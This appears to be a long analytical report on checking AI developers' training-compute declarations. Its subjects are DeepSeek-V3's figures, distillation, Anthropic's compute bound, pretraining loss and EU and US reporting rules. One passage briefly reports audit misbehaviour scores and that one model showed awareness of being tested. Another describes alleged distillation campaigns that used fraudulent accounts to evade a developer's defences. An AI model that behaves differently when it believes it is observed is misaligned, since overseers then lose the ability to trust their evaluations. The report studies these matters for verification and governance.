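operations required = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

operations possible = 2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The last factor is the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing one result by the other gives an implied utilization of 33%, well within the usual range of 20% to 60%. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s, because these chips have slower connections than H100s. By that standard, DeepSeek's utilization was high but plausible.

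The 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training, so a more exact check counts only the pre-training hours, which gives an implied utilization of 35%. The rule of six operations per parameter also omits some of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by DeepSeek's own researchers, gives a full count of about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. That raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the implied utilization to 39%.

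Zhao and colleagues report a utilization of 38.94% and a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, processing 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the figure DeepSeek had declared five months earlier.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. DeepSeek reports using 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2,664,000. The company therefore probably calculated its total from that rate and the number of tokens instead of adding up logged hours. If so, the total is not a separate measurement and may leave out idle time and restarts.

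### What 8-bit arithmetic changes

DeepSeek ran most of V3's large matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which in theory doubles the chip's speed, but kept attention and several other parts at higher precision. The appropriate peak speed is therefore between the 16-bit and 8-bit values. Epoch AI used an 8-bit peak of about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure for a slower version of the H800 that plugs into a standard expansion slot. Zhao and colleagues state that DeepSeek used the faster SXM version, so the 8-bit peak should be about 2.0 × 10¹⁵.

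| Assumed peak speed | Utilization at 222 billion operations per token | Utilization at 250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 35% | 39% |
| 8-bit, slower version of the chip | 23% | 26% |
| 8-bit, SXM version | 17% | 20% |

The lowest values are at or just below the bottom of the usual range, but there is a good explanation. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model whose specialised sub-networks sit on many chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek says that without special measures, its chips would have spent about as much time on communication as on computation.

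The choice of peak speed matters more for detecting a lie. If the declared hours are true but DeepSeek understated its tokens, and 60% is the highest believable utilization, the true operation count could be at most 1.7 times the declared one with the 16-bit peak, or 3.5 times with the 8-bit SXM peak. The limit is thus about twice as high for a developer that uses 8-bit arithmetic, and a verifier that does not know the number format cannot tell which limit applies.

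### What the check excludes

The check would expose a developer that falsified one number without adjusting the other to match. If DeepSeek had reported its true token count but only a tenth of its chip-hours, the implied utilization would have been about 350%, which is impossible. If it had reported its true chip-hours but only a tenth of its tokens, the implied utilization would have been 3.5%, far too low for well-run pre-training.

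It cannot expose a developer that reduces both numbers together. Written out, the calculation is

utilization = operations per token × (tokens ÷ chip-hours) ÷ peak operations per chip-hour

Tokens and chip-hours affect the implied utilization only through their ratio. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 44.4 trillion tokens using 8 million chip-hours and reported only a third of each, the implied utilization would still be 35%. Only verified training records or other evidence of the run's length could rule this out.

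Outsiders can confirm the other parts of the formula. The released model files give the number of active parameters, and the training speed can be tested, at least in principle. DeepSeek has published its software for 8-bit multiplication and for communication between chips, so a verifier with a similar cluster could train a copy of the model for a day and count the tokens it processed. This would show whether 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens is realistic, but the verifier would still have to rely on DeepSeek's figure for the total number of training tokens.

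Epoch AI argues that 14.8 trillion is a normal number of tokens, which is somewhat reassuring because Meta reported about the same number for Llama 3.1 405B. But both figures come from the developers themselves, so comparing them would not show whether both companies had understated their totals.

The number of chips DeepSeek had limits how far it could have understated the computation. A run with three times the declared computation would have occupied the 2,048 chips for about 163 days instead of 54, or about 6,100 chips for 54 days. If Patel and colleagues are right about the 20,000 H800s and H100s, DeepSeek could have performed about ten times the declared computation in 54 days by using all of them at the same efficiency. That would have been difficult, because the chips were spread over several sites and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, also used them for trading. The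 estimate shows only that DeepSeek had enough chips for a larger run than it declared, and a hundredfold understatement would have required a run far longer than 54 days.

There is no positive evidence that DeepSeek understated the run. Patel and colleagues suspected that the company left compute out of the R1 paper to avoid revealing that it had more chips than its public image suggested. The chip-hour figure DeepSeek later published for R1-Zero was low, but it is also self-reported.

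### The run, the research and the chips

Much of the dispute came from comparing three different quantities.

| Quantity | What it includes | Figure for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | The training that produced the released model | $5.6 million, declared by DeepSeek |
| Research compute | Final runs plus experiments, synthetic data and abandoned models | Not published |
| Hardware owned | Servers bought over several years, for all purposes | About $1.6 billion, estimated by Patel and colleagues |

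The hardware figure is nearly 300 times the cost of the final run, but the two are compatible because a company that owns a $1.6 billion fleet can use $5.6 million worth of chip time on one model.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of a company's research compute goes into final runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research compute spending in the documents for their January 2026 stock market listings. Denain and Wu took the compute of each company's released models, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it into dollars using assumed ranges for utilization and chip prices. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

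| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. The percentages measure spending, and experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the final runs' share of all FLOP is probably higher.

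If DeepSeek's share was between 10% and 23% and V3 was its only final run in the period, its research compute would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek is not in the sample and released other models. But it suggests that developing V3 really cost several times the headline figure, as DeepSeek's caveat implied and its critics argued.

The final run is still the right quantity for a baseline, because the other points on the curve are also final runs. Adding research compute for DeepSeek alone would multiply V3's plotted compute by four to ten and make an honest declaration look false. Research compute affects the curve through the better methods that developers find by experiment. A company that learns from others' published work can skip many of those experiments, so it will look efficient for its total budget.

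A developer's total spending on research compute also caps what its final runs can have cost. If the $141 million figure for MiniMax is right, its final runs cost at most 4.4 times what Denain and Wu estimate. For Z.ai the factor is 8.1, although its disclosed spending covers only services bought from other companies, not computers it owns. These caps are loose, but they come from financial documents rather than from the compute declarations a verifier wants to test.

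### Distillation as another explanation

A strong model with little declared compute may also owe its ability to another model. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1's release, and in February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. OpenAI said it had detected new methods for evading its defences.

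Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 150,000 of the exchanges, about 1%, to DeepSeek. It acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models.

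The US government took up the accusation in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Two days later, Anthropic published a further report accusing seven Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, and attributing 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

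China rejected the American claims, and a foreign ministry spokesperson urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). DeepSeek's researchers had earlier told the reviewers of the R1 paper that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train its base model contained some AI-generated text (Scientific American, 2025).

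The agencies' advisory is weak evidence about the original V3. It says DeepSeek used twelve American models to train V3 and R1, but most of them, such as GPT-5 (August 2025), did not exist when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The newer models could have contributed only to later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out before V3, but the advisory does not say how much of their output went into the first version. As of late October 2026, public disclosures still did not quantify distillation's role in Chinese AI, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

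The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a negligible part of 14.8 trillion training tokens even if each contained thousands. But Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek fine-tuned the final R1 on only about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, and concludes that a modest number of reasoning samples can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model.

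One case of distillation is undisputed because DeepSeek disclosed it. During V3's post-training, the company transferred reasoning skills from a teacher model in its own R1 series. The 5,000 chip-hours it lists for post-training are less than 0.2% of the total, and the cost table has no entry for training the teacher. If the teacher's reasoning training used about as many chip-hours as R1-Zero's, including it would add less than 4% to V3's total. Including the training of the model DeepSeek built the teacher from could add much more.

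### How a true figure distorts the curve

In the invented registry of five models, distillation can distort the fitted line even when every declaration is true. Suppose D's developer trained with only 10²⁵ FLOP and gained the other 10 points by distilling from E. D still scores 70, but that is now 8 points above the fitted line, enough to prompt an inquiry, and the other four models fall between 1.6 and 2.5 points below it. The verifier would see the same data if D's developer had used 10²⁶ FLOP and declared a tenth of it.

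If distillation becomes common, it can also hide a real understatement of compute. Suppose most models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP have gained 10 points from stronger teachers, and a curve fitted to them predicts a score of 70 at that level of compute. Suppose also that a model trained from scratch with 10²⁶ FLOP scores about 70. If its developer declares only 10²⁵ FLOP, the model's residual will be about zero.

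The obvious remedy is to count the teacher's compute, but the result depends on which part of it the verifier counts. Generating the training examples takes very little. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens and the teacher had 200 billion active parameters, generating them took

2 × 200 billion × 150,000 × 5,000 = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about one part in 11,000 of V3's own training compute. Even 151 million exchanges of that length would equal only 9% of it. Most of the missing compute went into training the teacher.

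Counting all the teacher's training overcorrects. If GPT-4 had been V3's teacher, adding Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 would raise V3's total more than sevenfold. The gap between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B would shrink from a factor of 11.5 to about 1.6, and the anomaly would almost disappear. But the same amount would be added to any model that learned even a little from GPT-4. In the registry, adding the 10²⁷ FLOP used to train D's teacher, E, to D's total would place D slightly to the right of E and 10 points below the true line.

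No simple rule gives the correct share of a teacher's compute to count toward its student, because the share depends on how much the student learned from the teacher. Legal rules can specify what compute developers must report, but applying the same rule to every model does not make models with different teachers comparable. For a baseline, it is safer to record a model's own compute and its teachers separately and to leave distilled models out of the fit, as Ho and colleagues do. The curve then describes models trained from scratch. If a distilled model lies above it, the verifier can investigate whether distillation explains the gap.

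This requires knowing which models are distilled. Asking a model who made it is not a reliable test. Denain and Wu note that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because the model may have learned to do so from AI-generated text on the web. The teacher's developer has better evidence, since it has records of which accounts used its model and how much text they received. Those records are independent of the student's developer, but they belong to a competitor, so a treaty body would need to examine them itself. When a company distils from its own unreleased model, as DeepSeek did for V3, it holds the records for both teacher and student.

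## Claude and GPT models in 2026: compute withheld, then partly bounded

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to check one count against another, but the companies with the strongest models publish far less. On December 7, 2026, Our World in Data asked them to disclose the compute behind their models. According to Ritchie, one of the article's three authors, none of the leading models on its timeline has a figure from its developer, and almost every one from the past year lacks even a crude outside estimate. A baseline fitted to public data therefore has hardly any points in the range that matters most to a treaty body, so the verifier has to extend the curve from older or weaker models.

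### Would published figures be comparable?

Bachler and his co-authors want the figures to learn how much of the rise in AI capability comes from more compute, which moves models along the baseline curve, and how much comes from better methods, which raise the curve. They want to separate the two because each faces different limits. Compute depends on a few chip factories and on power supplies that can take years to expand. Better methods don't have these bottlenecks, so progress that came mainly from them could stay very fast and leave governments little time to react. Ritchie adds that the companies could publish the figures immediately, since they already need them for regulators.

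Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's summary, objected that companies would report FLOP in different ways, and that an operation on an old A100 chip is not worth the same as one on Nvidia's newer NVL72 system. The second point matters little for a count, because an operation counts once whichever chip performs it, although a registry should record whether it was an 8-bit or a 16-bit operation. The first point is more serious, because companies might differ on whether to include abandoned runs, the generation of synthetic data or the later stages of training. An agreed counting rule would remove most of these differences. Even without one, the errors would probably be smaller than those of outside estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30.

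### GPT-5 and the growing share of post-training

Outsiders find it especially hard to estimate the compute used in post-training, meaning reinforcement learning and everything else after pre-training, because it has changed so quickly. According to Epoch AI, most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed techniques that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

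OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, resulted from this change. Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it does better on many tasks. OpenAI had done heavy post-training on a smaller model. Doing the same with a model of GPT-4.5's size would have required more time and more experiments than the company could manage while rivals were catching up.

Anyone estimating the compute of such a model has to guess how much post-training it had. If r is post-training compute as a share of pre-training compute, then

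total training compute = pre-training compute × (1 + r)

Suppose an analyst knows the pre-training compute exactly but assumes a tenth of the true post-training compute. The true total is then 9% higher than the estimate if r, the assumed ratio of post-training to pre-training compute, is 0.01. It is 1.8 times the estimate if r is 0.1, and 5.5 times if r is 1. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, r would go from 0.01 to 1 in eight months. Outsiders' uncertainty about post-training compute was harmless for GPT-4o, but it could become the largest source of error in an estimate for a model released a year later.

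### Anthropic's upper bound

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave partial information about the compute used for its own models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer, published a record of how well successive Claude models predict text in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The same day, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, posted that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan adds in his article that many used considerably less.

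The statement's scope is easy to misread. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) took it to cover most of Anthropic's frontier models, and noted McCandlish's later clarification that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of AI compute on the forum, replied that it covers most of the models released in 2026, a group that includes small and mid-sized ones. On his reading, Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and so could Opus 5.5. He thinks the statement probably covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

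McCandlish's sentence is of limited use in a baseline because it names no model. A baseline needs a figure, or at least a range, for each model, and a bound on "most" models can't be applied with certainty to any particular one. The bound may also exclude the compute used to train teacher models. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from the larger Mythos 5. If so, training Opus 4.8 could have taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP while training Mythos 5 took well over that.

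Nesov had previously guessed that Anthropic initially trained Opus 4.x with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He had worked partly from the profit margin that the model's price should leave, which depends on its size and on how efficiently the chips run it. After the statement he changed several assumptions at once:

| Assumption for Opus 4.x | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
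| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training hardware, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The rule of six operations per parameter per token turns these into compute figures:

earlier: 6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

revised: 6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware assumptions give the same fourfold drop, because they halve both the number of chips and the speed of each chip. At 40% utilization, both versions imply a training run of about 12 weeks. Nesov's assumptions are therefore consistent, but several other combinations would also have brought the total below 10²⁶, and he chose among them by judgement.

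He also lowered his guess for a model that the statement doesn't cover, the larger one that Anthropic plans to start pre-training in January 2027. He now expects it to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, down from the 6 × 10²⁷ he had expected for a frontier model of that year. One declaration has changed outside estimates for several models, and if it were false, the error would carry over to all of them. A database that labelled them "estimated by an outsider" would not show how much they depend on the developer's statement.

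Epoch AI, unlike some other outsiders, had not guessed too high. In September 2025, it wrote that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by its estimate for GPT-4. Anthropic had expected faster growth. It told the business professor Ethan Mollick in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that Willison quotes.

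### How the correction moves the curve

Replacing a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with an upper bound of 10²⁶ makes a model look at least three times as efficient with the same scores. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, the model's residual rises by at least 0.18 if the curve stays fixed. That is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, given the spread that Mertens and colleagues found among the main developers. With Nesov's revised figure, the shift is about one standard deviation. A correction of this size can give a verifier reason to ask about a model that had looked ordinary.

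Guesses that are too high also distort the curve for everyone else. Suppose that in the invented registry, the developers of D and E disclose nothing and outsiders guess three times the true compute for both. The fitted slope falls from 10 to 8.7, but no residual exceeds 1.7 points, so the data give no sign that the guesses are wrong. Because of these overestimates, a new model that scores 80, and whose developer honestly declares 10²⁷ FLOP, would be 4.3 points above the line, close to the 5 points that trigger an inquiry.

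If the developers of D and E then state truthful upper bounds on compute, entering those bounds as the models' compute assumes that each model used as much as its bound allows. If the models used "considerably less", the line remains too flat. It is safer to treat each bound as the top of a range, which gives a minimum for the model's residual but no maximum. A lower bound on compute would have to come from other evidence, such as a lower limit on the model's size.

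The bound is also Anthropic's own claim, which no outsider has audited. A developer that had used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP but announced less than 10²⁶ would have prompted the same revisions. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and the figure fits its earlier remarks on cost, but those remarks came from Anthropic too. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that the company has argued since June 2026 for lowering the legal compute threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The bound supports that argument, since it suggests that the higher threshold can miss frontier models.

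If the figure is true, a verifier who used the old guesses to estimate the hardware a secret project needs would look for a site three or four times too large. backslashN calls this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then have cut the requirement to about a third, so a rival would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it.

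### Pretraining loss as another measure

Kaplan's article was a reply to OpenAI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed on November 22 that developers compare their models by pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

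A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, in this case 2, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A lower loss is better. The original scaling laws relate loss to compute, and loss does not saturate the way a benchmark does.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until methods for understanding and monitoring AI reach a stated milestone. He expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 is at 0.732.

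These values mean little outside OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, explains that OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Anthropic used different data, on which its first Claude model, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 and Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237. Anyone who compared the two companies' numbers directly would conclude that the first Claude model was already far beyond the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities.

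Differences in tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) add to the problem. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If one tokenizer makes 30% more tokens from the same text, an equally good predictor will have a 23% lower loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this, but developers would still need to test on the same text.

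Even one company's curve may have such breaks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. He also notes that OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small.

### What loss misses

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compares losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports:

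| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The OpenAI models' losses can be compared with one another but not with the Claude models' losses. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 is more capable. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

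This insensitivity is a strong argument against using loss alone to limit dangerous models, but it is useful to a verifier trying to detect hidden pre-training. Although GPT-4.5's benchmark scores lead to an underestimate of its compute, its loss is clearly below o3's, which correctly indicates more pre-training.

The Sonnet models show the opposite error. o1 scores 15.5 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's index and 0.51 above it on the scale of Ho and colleagues, where a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to 0.39. Ten times the compute therefore corresponds to roughly 12 points on Anthropic's index. Under a capability baseline, the 10.5-point rise from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet would imply seven or eight times the compute. The unchanged loss suggests that most of the rise came from post-training instead. But a developer could hide a large reinforcement learning run from a verifier that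 looked only at loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. None of this has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. To make a model look worse on a broad capability index, developers would have to sell a worse product or lie about the scores, and an audit could detect false scores more easily than a manipulated loss.

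Loss would be easiest to manipulate upward, which would help both a developer under a loss limit and one hiding compute. A higher loss corresponds to less compute on the baseline, so it would shrink the residual that reveals an understated declaration.

Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest current model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested. Developers might also move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. A verifier would then have trouble deciding which model to measure, because pre-training would have no clear end.

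### Does loss escape the circularity?

The effect of using loss depends on which axis of the baseline it replaces. If it replaces capability, the verifier plots loss against declared compute. The scatter may be smaller because differences in post-training no longer affect it, but the compute figures are unchanged, so the verifier would still miss an understatement common to all developers.

If loss replaces compute, the verifier no longer needs a declaration of compute. It can set limits on loss directly or plot capability against it. An inspector who arrives after training has to rely on records to check compute, but can measure loss again on unpublished text of their own choosing if they have access to the base model. Loss measures how good the pre-trained model is, but an inspector can't tell from it whether the developer used 10²⁶ FLOP or ten times as much with worse methods.

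Cotra and Denain find that log-perplexity on OpenAI's own curve fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. More compute, better methods or both could explain this. METR also found that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had not sped up as much, according to 机器之心, so the relationship between log-perplexity and capability isn't stable either.

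Anthropic's two disclosures do not show how much of Claude's recent improvement came from compute. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better methods, and thinks that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But his chart shows losses without compute figures, and McCandlish does not name the models when he gives a bound on compute. The models with the lowest losses may be the ones above the bound. If Anthropic published a compute figure for each point on the chart, outsiders could estimate how much of the fall in loss came from compute, though the estimate would depend on the company's own figures.

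For now, both the losses and the bound are self-reported, and an inspector would need unusual access to test either. The base model normally stays inside the company, and a developer could hand over an earlier, weaker version, so the inspector would have to confirm that the deployed model descends from the one tested. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators are to monitor key metrics, including how the company allocates its compute. With that access, they could repeat the loss tests. They would need training logs to check the 10²⁶ figure, and some way of knowing that the logs were complete.

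## Declarations to regulators: what is counted, who sees it and why it may be wrong

Developers of the strongest models withhold their compute figures from the public, but EU law requires them to report some of those figures to the European Commission. The Commission might therefore fit a better baseline than outsiders can. Its data would still come from the developers. The totals also depend on counting rules, which vary between jurisdictions and even within the EU's guidelines.

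### What the EU asks for

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was still in force in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. If the developer does not notify it, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative, according to its *Article 52* page.

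The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the figure. They aren't binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer can use either of the two usual methods, based on hardware or on the model's architecture. It can also use another method if its best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30%. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. The developer reports the total to two significant figures and describes how it made the estimate.

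The 30% tolerance matters little except near the threshold. A developer that honestly estimates 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't have to notify, even if the true total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. In a baseline, a 30% error is a shift of 0.11 on the logarithmic scale, while the efficiency of the main developers' models has a standard deviation of about 0.63, based on the spread Mertens and colleagues found.

Erben and colleagues recommended a stricter rule that would have every developer report both a hardware estimate and an architecture estimate, and the regulator take their geometric mean. In 23 pairs of such estimates, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission requires only one estimate. A notification alone therefore doesn't contain enough information to compare chip-hours with operations, as outsiders did for DeepSeek-V3, although the Commission can ask for the missing inputs.

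The notified figure may also be a forecast, because developers should estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins and notify then if they expect to pass the threshold. Article 52 doesn't require a second notification when a model already over the threshold gets more training. If a developer notifies 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later uses as much again for reinforcement learning, the notified figure is half the true total. The technical documentation is a better source for a baseline, since developers must keep it up to date. It must state the computing resources, training time and energy consumption, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

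### What goes into the total

Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, post-training and generating synthetic training data that the developer keeps private. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out compute used for failed experiments, safety tests, generating publicly accessible synthetic data, and training either reward models (which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning) or the teacher model in distillation.

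This broad definition is used to decide whether a model is above the threshold, and it applies to the models that are. For smaller general-purpose models, the guidelines count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. A database that recorded each model under its own definition would switch definitions at 10²⁵ FLOP. Two models built by the same recipe, one on each side of the threshold, would appear to differ in efficiency only because the larger one's figure includes synthetic data.

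Modified models cause a bigger discrepancy. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model already classed as posing systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The company then reports only the compute used for the modification. If the original took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the modification 1.1 × 10²⁵, the total is 4.1 × 10²⁵, but the company reports 1.1 × 10²⁵. In the invented registry, where ten times the compute is worth 10 points, the model would stand 5.7 points above the true line, enough to trigger an inquiry even though the company followed the rules.

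### Who sees the figures and who checks them

The notifications go to the Commission's AI Office, which has to protect trade secrets. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, but Article 52 doesn't require the list to include compute figures. Outsiders can't use these declarations to build their own baseline or to check one that the Commission builds.

The Commission would also have little data on models trained with less compute. Developers keep the figures for models below the threshold in their own files until the AI Office or a national authority asks for them. Free open-source models below the threshold are exempt from the documentation duty. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission would have to add public figures for small and old models to cover a wide enough range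 of compute.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. The office prefers to settle questions in technical discussions and to keep its formal powers for cases where those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

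*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has set up an independent technical way to verify reported training compute. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating compute from energy consumption, in addition to the estimates based on hardware and architecture. The energy figure in the documentation also comes from the developer, but an electricity supplier has its own meter readings.

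Cloud companies are another possible source, because they record how much their customers use chips in order to bill them. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign governments to cooperate or developers to volunteer the records. The records are also less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Under this rule, all 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the modified model above would count. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or the teacher models used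 in distillation, so a distilled model seems to fall under the law only if its own training exceeds the threshold.

SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report their compute totals. They must publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, and the law sets up channels for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Each developer compares its own total with the threshold, and the state learns at most that the developer considers itself covered.

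New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. Neither duty requires a compute figure. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act closer to California's law.

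A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report their total training compute but specified no way of verifying it, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) pointed out at the time.

### Two lawful totals for one run

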